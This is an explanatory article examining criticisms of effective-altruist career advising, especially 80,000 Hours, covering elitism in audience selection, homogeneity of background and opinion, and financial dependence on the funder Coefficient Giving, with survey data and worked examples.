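# Criticisms of effective-altruist career advising: elitism, homogeneity and dependence on one funder

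## The advisers, the funder and the three complaints

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. Scholars at Oxford first formalised the idea. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, now counts tens of thousands of participants in more than 70 countries. Some give money to charities. Others choose jobs by asking where they could do the most good, and a handful of organisations advise them. The largest is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started in Oxford in 2011. Its advice is free, and for the past decade it has put the risks of artificial intelligence at the top of its list of problems to work on.

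Critics inside and outside the movement say that 80,000 Hours and similar advisers speak mainly to graduates of elite universities, and that people who take their advice end up thinking alike. They also object that one philanthropic funder pays for both the advice and many of the jobs they recommend.

### Why careers, and why AI

Effective altruists start from the claim that ways of doing good differ enormously in how much they achieve. *Effective altruism in depth* illustrates this with the cost of saving a life. Governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one, while insecticide-treated bednets in the poorest countries save a child's life for about $5,500. If gaps like that are common, what people work on matters more than how hard they work. So effective altruists compare problems before they compare solutions, and look for problems that are large, tractable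 (more work would help) and neglected (few people are working on them).

MacAskill and Todd applied this to jobs. Their organization, 80,000 Hours, is named for the length of a career of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. According to 80,000 Hours, the two were about to graduate, found that ordinary career advice hardly covered which jobs do the most good, and gave a lecture on the question in February 2011. Several people in the audience changed their plans. The founders reasoned that helping even a couple of people into better careers would multiply what they could achieve alone.

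The current strategy of 80,000 Hours rests on much the same reasoning, plus an assumption that career impact is often heavy-tailed in the most important areas. A quantity is heavy-tailed when a few cases make up most of the total, as with personal wealth or book sales. If careers are like that, an adviser with limited time should spend it on the few people most likely to have the largest impact. Much of the dispute about elitism is over whether the assumption holds and whether anyone can identify those people at age 22.

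AI reached the top of the list by the same test. A catastrophe that wiped out humanity, or left it without control over its own future, would be about the largest problem possible, especially for longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. 80,000 Hours also says that only a few thousand people work on reducing these risks, a field called AI safety, compared with millions on conventional social issues. It thinks they can still make a difference because laws and norms around AI are not yet settled. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours went further and said it would put its proactive effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the thinking work people now get paid for. It would do little or no new research on careers in unrelated areas. It admitted that those areas would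 lose out and called the change a bet that might fail.

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, disputes that the movement simply followed the argument. After four years of reading its online forums and websites, Gleiberman analysed 4,836 documents and concluded that the AI agenda was there from the beginning, "hidden in plain sight", while global poverty was the public face that drew in recruits. Part of the evidence is a 2012 remark by MacAskill that new effective altruists tend to begin with poverty or animal suffering, then hear the arguments about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) and are often persuaded.

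That remark is good evidence that a leader noticed the drift and liked it, but much weaker evidence of a plan to mislead, since any movement hopes people will change their minds after hearing its arguments. Gleiberman also chose not to interview members, so the documents are much better evidence of what leaders wrote than of why recruits changed their minds. Defenders had answered an earlier version of the charge in *Effective altruism is a big tent*, a reply to the journalist Dylan Matthews, who had complained that the movement was turning from poverty to AI. They wrote that working out which problems to focus on had always been half of the project.

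### What 80,000 Hours does

Some of 80,000 Hours' services reach a mass audience. Its website offers a career guide, profiles of global problems and reviews of career paths, and the organisation counted 6.6 million visits to it in 2024. Its podcast released 45 long interviews that year, and a video programme followed in 2025. An extra reader or listener costs almost nothing, so 80,000 Hours doesn't have to turn anyone away from these services.

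The other services deal with individuals. Advisers held 1,317 one-to-one calls in 2024, when 9,444 people applied for one. A job board listed about 5,500 vacancies. A less publicly visible headhunting service sends hiring managers in AI safety and governance lists of possible candidates. It ran 129 searches in 2024 and supplied nearly 4,000 names.

80,000 Hours judges its success largely by plan changes, its term for a major career decision that a person says they might not have made without its help. Over 3,000 people have reported one. The figure depends on people guessing what they would otherwise have done, which is hard even for an honest respondent, but it does suggest that the advice moves people. So does the movement's own 2024 survey, in which 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important for their getting involved in EA, more than named anything else. (The survey naturally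 misses people who looked at the advice and walked away.)

Besides 80,000 Hours, the field includes the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports hundreds of student and city groups; smaller advisers such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers; and a growing number of training programmes and fellowships in AI safety. Many of these programmes accept outsiders, and most of those in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning.

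### Coefficient Giving and the triangle

80,000 Hours gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. The funder began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in June 2017. Good Ventures is still the main source of the money it directs, though other donors are joining. Coefficient Giving (2025) put their share at over $100 million in 2024 and more than double that in 2025, and said the new name was part of its effort to attract more of them.

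Much of the money goes to malaria, farm animals and other causes unrelated to AI. Some goes to capacity building, meaning grants to increase the number and skill of people working on a problem rather than to fund the work itself. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted from *The Washington Post*, put Open Philanthropy's spending on an AI safety "pipeline of talent" at nearly half a billion dollars. That total includes think tanks and research funding as well as students, so it overstates spending on recruitment. The student spending included a fellowship that could pay campus organisers up to $80,000 a year. An Open Philanthropy employee, commenting on the forum post *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, defended the spending, saying that AI could threaten billions of lives and that it was encouraging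 to see students take an interest.

The funder supports other career advisers too. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) lists grants to several, including a network for policy students at top US universities. The funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that "we do fund a lot of the EA infrastructure."

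Coefficient Giving funds both 80,000 Hours and many of the employers to which 80,000 Hours sends people through its calls, job board and lists of candidates. *Our donors*, published by 80,000 Hours, lists Coefficient Giving as the only donor in the top bracket, above £20 million in total, and no other donor passes £2 million. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation of the kind 80,000 Hours tries to staff, got started with Coefficient Giving's help and received a $36 million grant from it in November 2025. A student could read an article, take a call and accept a job, all funded by Coefficient Giving's money. 80,000 Hours also says that it draws on Coefficient Giving's research, so some of its reasoning comes from the same source as its funding.

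### Three complaints, and what would count as evidence

Critics often combine the complaints about audience, opinion and money, but each could be true while the others are false, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

The complaint about audience is that the advisers address a small, privileged group. 80,000 Hours would concede part of this, since it openly aims at English speakers, typically aged 18 to 45, who are "unusually high in ability". The sharper version of the complaint is that advisers use an elite university degree as a stand-in for ability, though the two are different. An elite university here means one in the top 10, 15 or 25 of a world ranking. The cut-off matters because the share of people from top-25 universities will always be at least as large as the share from the top 10.

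Research and policy jobs everywhere go disproportionately to graduates of famous universities, so counting elite graduates among the advisers' recruits won't settle the elitism complaint. A useful test would compare the recruits with people in similar work who never met an EA adviser. The complaint is stronger if the recruits come from elite universities much more often than those people do, or if outreach money goes mostly to a few campuses. It is weaker if the shares are similar. Evidence that impact is heavy-tailed, with a few people having far more than the rest, would help to justify being selective, but it would not justify selecting by university unless the university also predicts who those few will be.

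One complaint is that the advice narrows the range of opinion in the field. Critics usually call this homogeneity, a word that covers similarity of background (education, sex, race, age) as well as of opinion. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, described the movement as "an overwhelmingly white male group" centred on Oxford and Silicon Valley, and argued that its ideology was driving the research agenda in AI. A demographic survey can check that description, but it can't establish the argument, because people of the same background often disagree.

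People can come to share opinions through deference, which means adopting a view because certain people hold it, without judging the reasons oneself. Selecting people for value-alignment can have the same effect. This is EA's term for agreement with the movement's outlook as a test for hiring or trust, and is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems. Evidence for the homogeneity complaint would be people who hold firm views on AI but can't explain them, readers who take away a cruder message than the one on the page, and employers who screen for agreement. Open disagreement among people who took the same advice would weaken the complaint. Digital Journal's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) notes accusations of "cult-like behavior", which are too vague to test in this way.

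However, according to 80,000 Hours' *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising*, the calls help most those who are already open to the possibility of rapid AI progress and hope to work on one of the organisation's priority problems. People who agree with 80,000 Hours after a call may therefore have largely agreed with it before. The same page reports that 76% of the people 80,000 Hours advised say they switched to plans with a higher impact, which suggests that the advice influences their choice of jobs but doesn't show whether it changes their beliefs.

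The complaint about money is partly about funder dependence, which means that an organisation could not keep its present size if one donor left. Accounts and donor lists can largely establish this, and the best evidence against it would be an organisation that stayed the same size after its main donor left. 80,000 Hours separated from its parent charity, Effective Ventures, in April 2025 and expected to gain legal, financial and reputational independence from it, but its main donor stayed the same.

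The rest of the complaint is that dependence affects judgement. In September 2022, two months before Samuel Bankman-Fried's company collapsed, a pseudonymous critic warned that the movement's reliance on very rich donors such as Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, created potential conflicts with its mission (quoted in Carmichael 2023, *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*).

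A newer worry is that the movement has grown too close to AI companies, as Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz's wealth is heavily exposed to AI and worries that a crash in AI valuations would also reduce the funding. That would make funder dependence worse even if no donor chose to leave.

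### A conflict of interest is not yet biased advice

An adviser has a conflict of interest when they have a reason, apart from the advisee's good, to favour some advice. 80,000 Hours has one because it needs to stay in good standing with its main donor, Coefficient Giving, which gives it a reason to speak well of the organisations that donor supports. The conflict would exist even if nobody at Coefficient Giving had ever mentioned a grantee to 80,000 Hours staff and every piece of advice were excellent.

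Bias is harder to establish, because one has to know what an adviser without the tie would have said. Finding that many of the recommended employers receive the funder's money would not be enough. Adviser and funder come out of the same movement and rank problems by the same criteria, so they would probably like many of the same organisations even if no money passed between them. Advisers also have few other places to send people. Berger told Smith that the infrastructure Redwood belongs to "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and an adviser with no ties who recommended AI safety nonprofits would still send many people to Coefficient Giving's grantees.

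80,000 Hours has ranked AI first since 2016, and its donor list shows the funder's first gift in 2017, so the money does not seem to have caused the ranking. But a funder can shape the advice people hear without changing any adviser's mind, by paying for the adviser it already agrees with. 80,000 Hours grew from the equivalent of about 15 full-time staff in 2020 to more than 50 today. An equally honest adviser with a different ranking and no such donor might still have only a couple of staff.

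The informative cases are therefore those in which good advice conflicts with the funder's interests, such as a Coefficient Giving grantee that 80,000 Hours has reason to warn people about, or a strong employer that Coefficient Giving has declined to support.

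## 80,000 Hours' choice of a selective audience

From 2016 the core of the 80,000 Hours website was an informal career guide that almost any graduate could follow. In 2018 the staff decided to replace it with a series of articles called "key ideas", which would be more serious and go deeper. In its annual review for that year, 80,000 Hours said that it mainly wanted to help "talented graduates aged 20-35", that the guide was too basic for many of them, and that its older material might put them off. In *Our mistakes*, a public list of errors that they kept up until early 2023, the staff included not making the switch sooner.

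80,000 Hours' staff called the best applicants for one-to-one advice "tier 1", meaning people who cared a lot about social impact and had a good chance of entering a "priority path", one of the careers the organisation ranked highest. Its typical example was someone who had studied computer science at one of the world's top 20 universities, had read its material on AI safety and wanted help moving into a relevant graduate programme. A doctor hoping to switch to preventing catastrophic pandemics would also count, so attending a famous university was typical but not formally required. That year 3,800 people joined the waiting list, and the staff guessed that about a tenth of them were tier 1. 217 people got advice.

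Staff explained the choice to a critic on the movement's online forum at about the same time. They could offer broad advice to a large share of graduates, or look for the few people who could fill particular skill shortages in the problems they thought most important. They believed the narrower job would do more good, and nobody else was doing it. They also said that their earlier articles for a broader audience, on allied health, web design and executive search, had taken a long time to write and, as far as they knew, had changed nobody's plans.

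The bar was higher still for technical AI safety research. According to 80,000 Hours, some key people in the field told its staff in early 2018 that such research suited only people who could get into roughly the top three machine learning PhD programmes in the world. By the end of the year the published advice set the bar at a top 10 programme, and the staff were still unsure what to recommend. That left some people they had advised in 2017 following old recommendations. The staff did not feel confident enough to tell them to change course, and took comfort that a machine learning degree also leads to AI policy, engineering and well-paid jobs that can fund donations.

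The threshold was based on where someone could get a place, which is a better test of research ability than where they took their first degree. But it moved from three programmes to ten within a year on the word of a few experts, so it was a rough guess, and people were planning five years of study around it.

### The people it would not serve

Many people in the movement still thought 80,000 Hours was a general careers service. In April 2020 it tried to correct this with a forum post on what it would and would not do. More than half of its effort would go to English speakers aged 20 to 35 with at least a 5% chance of succeeding in a priority path. About 30% would go to other ways of working on its priority problems, and 20% to a wider range of roles and causes.

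The post also listed people 80,000 Hours could not do much for. They included people who wanted to work on global health or factory farming, people who needed advice in another language or about countries outside the US and UK, and people over 35 or under 20. The list also covered people who wanted to donate or campaign part-time without changing jobs, and those who could make a worthwhile career change but not into a priority path or something close to it. The staff hoped other groups would help these people. In its 2019 review, 80,000 Hours had already admitted that saying this earlier might have encouraged such groups to start sooner.

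The post addressed the worry that this audience amounted to graduates of the world's 20 best universities. It replied that priority paths included junior government jobs, which many people get without such a degree, and that about half the staff of EA organisations hadn't attended a top 20 university. The second point is weaker than it seems, because if the other half did attend one, these organisations draw on a tiny group of universities far more heavily than ordinary employers do.

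One commenter pointed out that 80,000 Hours' narrow focus would matter less if somebody else were introducing newcomers to the movement on a similar scale, but nobody was.

### What changed in 2023 and after

The old guide stayed on the website after the 2018 decision, which made an unplanned comparison possible. 80,000 Hours (2023) reported that time spent on the site had fallen by more than it expected after the switch. Its user survey also suggested that people who had changed careers were more likely to have found and used the old guide. The guide had a head start of several years, so the survey result is weak evidence that it worked better. But the staff had expected to lose casual readers and gain serious ones, and they seem to have lost casual readers without gaining serious ones. They rewrote the guide and brought it back, and in the first month newsletter sign-ups were roughly three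 times those of the month before.

The new guide was easier to read, but 80,000 Hours had not gone back to advising everyone. When it asked forum members for comments, it described the target audience as about the 100,000 young adults in the English-speaking world "most likely to have high-impact careers", mainly aged 18 to 24. Even if all of them were American, they would make up about one in 300 of the roughly 30 million Americans of that age.

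To reach this audience, 80,000 Hours also spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships in about two and a half years. In 2025 it concluded that they weren't bringing in enough of the most promising users for the money, and it planned to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to $1 million. It has also widened the stated age range of its audience to 18 to 45.

80,000 Hours is most selective about its one-to-one calls. The numbers of applications and calls below come from its 2025 review, and the last column gives their ratio.

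| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 |

The fall from 31% to 14% is only a rough guide to the change in the acceptance rate. Some people have several calls, some apply more than once, and some accepted applicants never book. A person who applies in December may talk to an adviser in January, which matters when applications more than double in a year. 80,000 Hours has also begun to offer calls to talented people who never applied, and it has revised some of its older figures because its tracking changed. The April 2020 post put the share of applicants it could speak to at about 20%, well below the 31% in the table.

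Applications for 80,000 Hours' advising grew about tenfold in four years while calls grew less than fivefold, so the share of applicants who got a call fell. The staff also raised their standard for applicants, which 80,000 Hours says cut the number of calls by about 20%, but the share would have fallen even without this change. The head of advising has told organisers of local groups that people whose main interest lies outside AI now face a higher bar than those who want to work on it.

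### Readers who conclude that they have nothing to offer

In February 2020, two months before the post about its audience, 80,000 Hours published blunt criticism of itself in *Anonymous contributors answer*. Its staff had asked people whose careers they admired to describe the organisation's biggest flaws, and had promised not to name them.

One interviewee knew many competent people who donated a lot and took part in the movement's discussions, but who thought the 80,000 Hours site was for people "vastly more impressive than they are". This made them sad, and some drifted away. The interviewee objected to a public website that left many readers believing they could contribute nothing, but not to an organisation that privately matched elite people with the best jobs. 80,000 Hours was already rewriting its guide for a more advanced audience, and another interviewee warned against this because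 a reputation for elitism could limit the movement's growth.

Another contributor thought the organisation was badly designed for people from poor backgrounds, a large group that good advice could help enormously and that nobody was addressing. But not all the interviewees wanted more openness. One wanted ten full-time staff, each organising ten of the most influential American campuses, so that future politicians and philanthropists would learn the movement's ideas as students.

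These people had done well in their careers and were mostly describing the feelings of others, so the interviews are good evidence that the problem exists but not of how large it is. The 2018 forum critic had similarly reported that many friends felt demoralised, alienated and hopeless after reading the site. The critic partly blamed the articles for being vague about what it takes to get a given job, which left readers unable to tell whether they had a chance. The articles also offered little for people whose first plan failed, although most people who aim at very competitive jobs will need a second plan.

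The staff apologised but doubted that a "huge fraction" of readers felt this way, because others had written that the site made them more ambitious, though no one had data on this. In its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours conceded that it can easily count the people its material attracts but rarely hears from those it puts off. Letters from happy readers therefore can't show that unhappy ones are rare.

Around 2021, Niel Bowerman and Michelle Hutchinson, then on the 80,000 Hours advising team, posted plans to offer more calls. One commenter replied that people often apply at an emotional moment and find it hard not to read a rejection as "you are not good enough". Another, from a lower-middle-class family and a little-known university, said most of the careers on the site were out of reach without paying for more education, and disliked seeing help go to people who already had plenty.

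Hutchinson replied that turning people down was the worst part of the job, and that the team had spent much of the previous year looking for an alternative without finding one as effective. Hutchinson said a refusal meant only that the advisers expected to be more useful to someone else, and was candid that they would often judge wrongly because the form was short, which is a reason to worry about their judgements.

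Some commenters thought that selecting privileged people wasted the advisers' time, because such people would succeed anyway. Hutchinson disagreed, arguing that someone with an excellent degree may know nobody in the field and need an introduction. This seems right for a student who has never met anyone in AI policy, but less convincing for the president of a student EA group at Harvard. Hutchinson admitted that such cases were hard to call.

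### Heavy tails and scarce advisers

The defence of selection rests on the assumption that career impact is heavy-tailed and on the scarcity of advisers' time.

80,000 Hours' own records look heavy-tailed. 80,000 Hours used to score each career plan change at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, according to how much good it expected the change to add. By the end of 2018 it had recorded 1,986 changes worth 1 point, 133 worth 10, 20 worth 100 and one worth 1,000. The top 21 changes, about 1% of the total, accounted for nearly half of the points.

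The scores were the staff's own estimates, however, so they partly reflect the belief they are meant to support. They were also too high. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, asked some of the people behind the top changes what they would have done otherwise, and some gave 80,000 Hours much less credit than it had claimed. 80,000 Hours reports that Cotra estimated it had overstated its impact on the tracked changes by a factor of two, and that five of the changes at 100 points or more failed its new standard. Even if the whole error lay in the top 21, halving their points would leave them with almost a third of the total, so the points would still be concentrated in a few cases. But the staff scored people after helping them, so the scores don't show that anyone could have picked out the top people beforehand.

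Scarcity is a good reason to be selective about calls but not about the website, where, as 80,000 Hours itself points out, an extra reader costs roughly nothing. The staff made the website selective because one text can't suit everybody. Some people well placed to enter a priority path had told them that they found the old guide too simple and had stopped reading it. This is a real difficulty, but the survey that led to the guide's return suggests that the staff overestimated it.

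80,000 Hours does have too few advisers to speak to everyone who applies for a call. Its *Open position*, a May 2026 advertisement for up to three new advisers, sets a workload of 10 to 12 conversations a week. At 10 a week for 46 weeks, one adviser would hold 460 calls a year, so 80,000 Hours would need about 20 advisers to talk once to everyone who applied in 2024. Its *Half-year update* reports that it had four at the end of 2025, when it had just put candidates through three multi-day assessments and signed up one.

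Money isn't the main obstacle to hiring more advisers. Twenty advisers on the advertised London salaries of £105,000 to £125,000 would cost £2.1 million to £2.5 million a year before overheads, less than half of what 80,000 Hours spent in 2024. It says staffing is the bottleneck, and good advisers may well be hard to find. But in 2024 it was also spending $3 million a year on marketing, which presumably attracted some applicants it then turned away. The shortage of advisers is partly a result of how it chose to grow.

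### What heavy tails do and don't justify

Screening for ability is different from screening by university, as a hypothetical example can show. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 advising calls. A call with any of the ten exceptional applicants adds 100 units of impact, and a call with anyone else adds 1. The advisers don't know which applicants are exceptional. Two hundred of the applicants went to an elite university, say one in the world's top 25.

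| How the advisers choose 100 people | Exceptional people they can expect to reach | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|
| By lottery | 1 | 199 |
| By a perfect test of ability | 10 | 1,090 |
| By lottery among elite graduates, if university is unrelated to ability | 1 | 199 |
| By lottery among elite graduates, if 5 of the 10 exceptional people are among them | 2.5 | 348 |
| By an application form that picks out 7 of the 10 | 7 | 793 |

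Choosing people for calls with a perfect test does more than five times as well as choosing them by lottery. The whole advantage comes from the heavy tail, the few people who gain far more from a call than the rest. The heavy-tail argument therefore supports selection by ability.

The heavy tail supports selection by university only as far as university predicts ability. If the two are unrelated, choosing elite graduates is no better than choosing at random. In the fourth row, an elite graduate is four times as likely as anyone else to be exceptional. That is a strong link, so the filter improves on chance, but it also permanently excludes five of the ten exceptional people, and advising each of them is worth as much as 100 ordinary calls. The loss from such a crude filter grows as the tail gets heavier.

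A mediocre application form does better than the university filter here because advisers use it to assess every applicant. They could also ask about university on the form, but that would help only if it added information that the other answers didn't.

Critics say that admission to selective universities partly measures family money. They point to Harvard, which accepted 33% of applicants with family ties to the university between 2014 and 2019, compared with about 6% of applicants overall. Children of Harvard graduates are probably stronger applicants than average, so favouritism doesn't explain the whole gap. The best reply to the critics is that employers know little about a 21-year-old, and a university's admissions office has at least done some sifting. By mid-career, people have a work record, and their university should matter much less.

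Someone who hired for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, reported that it had screened perhaps 10,000 applicants for more than 50 jobs, several of them senior. This person, who had not attended an elite university, had noticed no correlation between a background like Harvard or Oxford and doing well on the test tasks, getting the job or succeeding in it.

Another forum member was surprised, because 5 of the 12 people on one of its teams had degrees from places like Yale and Cambridge. If background made no difference, nearly half of the applicants would have needed such degrees too. The hirer then counted 13 of 41 research and executive staff (32%) who had studied or done postdoctoral work at a top 25 university, and 5 of 12 (42%) among those who managed people. In the movement's 2019 survey, 22% of those who named their university had attended one in the top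 20. The hirer admitted that this might undercut the original point.

The staff shares undercut the impression a little. They use different cut-offs, and in a staff of 41 the difference between 22% and 32% is four people. A more serious problem is that Rethink Priorities did not record where its applicants had studied, so nobody could check the impression against data. Its experience does support using test tasks, because an employer who has watched a candidate do the work has much less need to know where the candidate studied.

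80,000 Hours has no such test for its calls. Its application form has asked only two substantive questions, about which problems the applicant finds most pressing and which careers they are considering. Its published criteria include the ability to excel in a challenging career, but not attendance at a particular university, and it encourages people from underrepresented backgrounds to apply. However, with such a short form, reviewers have little besides the applicant's record to judge ability by, and a student's record is mostly their university and course.

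An AI system now screens applications first. The staff based its criteria on more than 20,000 applications they had reviewed by hand and over 6,000 calls. When they are highly confident that its decision matches their own judgement, they may apply it without further human review. On the page that explains this, 80,000 Hours also tells rejected applicants that "we read every application individually". The organisation says that it has tested the system rigorously for fairness, and applicants can ask for another review. But if the staff gave too much weight to famous universities in those 20,000 decisions, a system that reproduces their judgement will do the same. 80,000 Hours could check for this by comparing acceptance rates for applicants who wrote similar answers but studied at different universities. To learn whether the preference was a mistake, it would also have to find out what some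 of the rejected applicants went on to do.

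## The 2020 survey that traced recruits to a few universities

In the autumn of 2020, Open Philanthropy picked people it already considered promising and asked them how they had got there. Learning whether famous universities produce better recruits would have required a harder study that followed both the people advisers helped and the people they turned away.

The survey covered people who did longtermist work or were interested in it, which mostly meant work on AI risk, protection against pandemics and other biological threats, and building the EA movement. Eli Rose and Claire Zabel, who worked on Open Philanthropy's movement-building grants, ran the project. Rose wrote in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the purpose was to make better decisions about grants to support these people and increase their number.

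### Who got an invitation

Open Philanthropy looked for people who met four conditions:

- They did, or were interested in, work that its longtermist staff saw as a priority.
- Its staff or advisers expected their careers to do a great deal of good.
- That opinion of them had risen a lot since mid-2017, so that their answers would mostly concern recent influences.
- They knew the movement's ideas or people well enough not to find a long, personal questionnaire odd.

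Open Philanthropy told its advisers to judge the condition about careers by whether they would give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation rather than lose the person from the field for good. The advisers were well-connected people in areas such as technical AI safety and biosecurity, and some worked at organisations that the survey asked about. Zabel then adjusted their suggestions.

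Of the 242 people invited, 217 answered, or about 90%, which is a high rate for a form that took around three hours, even with a $200 reward. Refusals therefore can't have distorted the results much. The choice of whom to invite matters far more, and Open Philanthropy expected to have missed many people because its advisers didn't know them.

### How the points and weights worked

Respondents rated 34 "influences", which were organisations, pieces of writing, and places for discussion such as local EA groups. An influence earned 1 point if it had slightly helped a respondent to have a positive impact, 3 if it had helped, and 10 if it had helped a lot, an answer each person could give only three times. Hindrances subtracted 1, 3 or 10 points. If somebody ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped", Open Philanthropy took the average, (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1. It then divided each influence's total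 points by the total for all influences.

The staff also gave each respondent a weight, their best guess at how much good the person's career would do. Two people with a weight of 50 counted as much as one person with a weight of 100. One adviser, who didn't know all 217 respondents, gave them provisional weights based on their career plans and CVs. Other advisers changed the weights they disagreed with, and the staff averaged the results. Most people ended up below 100, and a few far above it.

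Weights can reverse a result. Suppose a person with a weight of 300 says a student group "helped", which scores 3 points, and a person with a weight of 30 says the same group "helped a lot", which scores 10. The second answer counts for more without weights, but the first counts for more with them, by 900 points to 300. Weighted results therefore depend heavily on the funder's opinion of a few people. Open Philanthropy admitted to "profound uncertainty" about these opinions and noted that people who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights. It kept the weights private, which was considerate to the respondents but leaves outsiders unable to check the weights.

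### What the respondents reported

*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) found that 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, as undergraduates or later. The top 15 came from averaging two well-known world rankings. Adding the University of California, Berkeley, the most debatable omission, would raise the figure to 66%. The figure for undergraduate study alone was 44%.

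Local groups showed an even stronger concentration. Respondents named 66 of them, and Rose worked out how the groups' impact points were divided.

| Groups | Share of all groups' points, unweighted | Share, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at top-15 universities | 56% | 61% |
| Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

Groups at those four universities took about four-fifths of the points that went to top-15 universities, and nearly nine-tenths after weighting.

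These are shares of only the credit that went to groups. Of the credit given to all 34 influences, organisations got 60% to 70%, writing got 20% to 30%, and groups and other discussion places got 10% to 20%. The four universities' groups therefore got at most about a tenth of the total. Groups looked much more important when respondents described in their own words what had helped them, with local groups coming first or tying for first with 80,000 Hours.

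Open Philanthropy's own score is the clearest example of this. The organisation ranked first or second when respondents chose from a list, but 13th or 15th when they answered unprompted. Respondents knew Open Philanthropy was asking, and their answers weren't anonymous to it. Rose sensibly advised readers to mostly ignore this ranking, though the same courtesy may have raised the scores of other organisations that respondents knew Open Philanthropy funded.

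The staff had also thought it plausible that a few programmes would be over 100 times as influential as the others. The best of the 34 scored about 40 times as much as the worst, and none got more than 10% of the points. The distribution was much less heavy-tailed than the one advisers expect among careers.

### The movement at large

Anyone can take the EA Survey, the movement's other main survey. Its respondents appear to come from much less elite universities, but its figures use several cut-offs and most of them can't be compared with Rose's.

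| Survey | Cut-off | Study counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy 2020 | Top 15 | Any | 61% |
| Open Philanthropy 2020 | Top 15 | Undergraduate | 44% |
| EA Survey 2019 | Top 15, same list | Undergraduate | About 15% |
| EA Survey 2019 | Top 20 | Undergraduate | 20% |
| EA Survey 2022 | Top 10 | Any | 11.8% |
| EA Survey 2022 | Top 25 | Any | 18.4% |
| EA Survey 2024 | Top 25 | Any | Almost 30% |

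The only fair comparison between the two surveys is Rose's, which applies the same list of 15 universities to undergraduate study in both. Of the people the funder's circle considered most promising, 44% had been undergraduates at one of those universities, compared with 15% of people who took the open survey.

The share of respondents from top-25 universities rose from 18.4% in 2022 to almost 30% in 2024, but about half of that rise probably comes from a difference in who was counted. Sleegers and Moss, in *EA Survey 2022*, put 38% of respondents in the top 100 and 61.3% outside the top 250. That would leave fewer than 1% for the 150 universities in between, so the 61.3% probably includes people who named no university. The 2024 figure seems to cover only the 1,652 people, out of 2,078, who did name one. As a share of all respondents, it would be about 24%. The number of people taking the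 survey also fell by about 40% between the two years, and nobody knows who dropped out.

The same surveys cover the sex, race and age of people in the movement. Analysts have since recalculated the earlier years' figures for sex and race to match the 2024 categories.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70.2% | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| Women | 27.5% | 29.3% | 26.3% |
| White | 80.5% | 78.0% | 75.0% |
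| Median age | 28 | 29 | 31 |

Rethink Charity, which ran the 2019 survey, originally reported 87% of respondents as white because it let people choose more than one category. About 62% of those who gave both their race and their sex were white men. That is a clear majority, but Gebru's phrase "an overwhelmingly white male group" exaggerates it. The sex ratio is more unusual than the racial mix, since most respondents live in majority-white countries and about half of people everywhere are women. Sleegers and Moss found more women among recent joiners, and no sign that men and women leave at different rates.

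Political views are more uniform than any of these. In 2024, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre left and 4.5% on the right or centre right. This is evidence that respondents share political opinions, but not that they agree about AI.

The EA Survey is also biased. Nobody has a list of all effective altruists to sample from, and Rethink Charity warned that its respondents were disproportionately people who follow the movement's media. Less involved people are less likely to answer. If the most committed effective altruists are more likely to have attended famous universities, the open survey overstates those universities' share of the whole movement.

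### Why the results don't show that elite recruits are better

The 2020 data can't support the conclusion that money spent at Stanford or Harvard achieves more than money spent elsewhere. Rose didn't draw that conclusion, but a grant-maker easily could.

However, 44% of respondents had been undergraduates at a top-15 university, and this share stayed the same when Open Philanthropy's staff weighted respondents by how much its advisers expected from them. It would have risen if the advisers had expected more from these graduates than from the others. This doesn't prove that university is irrelevant, because everybody in the sample had already passed the advisers' test, and a famous degree may have helped them pass it.

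That test is also why the survey can't measure success rates. Rose called the results "primarily data about success stories". Showing that Stanford's group works better than another would require knowing how many people joined each group and what happened to those who left. A group that produced ten researchers from 500 members has a lower success rate than one that produced three from 30. Rose noted that the respondents were probably a small fraction of their groups' members, and the rankings don't adjust for a programme's size or cost.

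The funder's circle also chose the sample, so an able researcher in Brazil whom none of the advisers had met could not appear in it, however useful the research was. And the survey left out people who reached the same jobs without ever meeting effective altruists, so it can't show whether the movement recruits more narrowly than the fields it recruits for.

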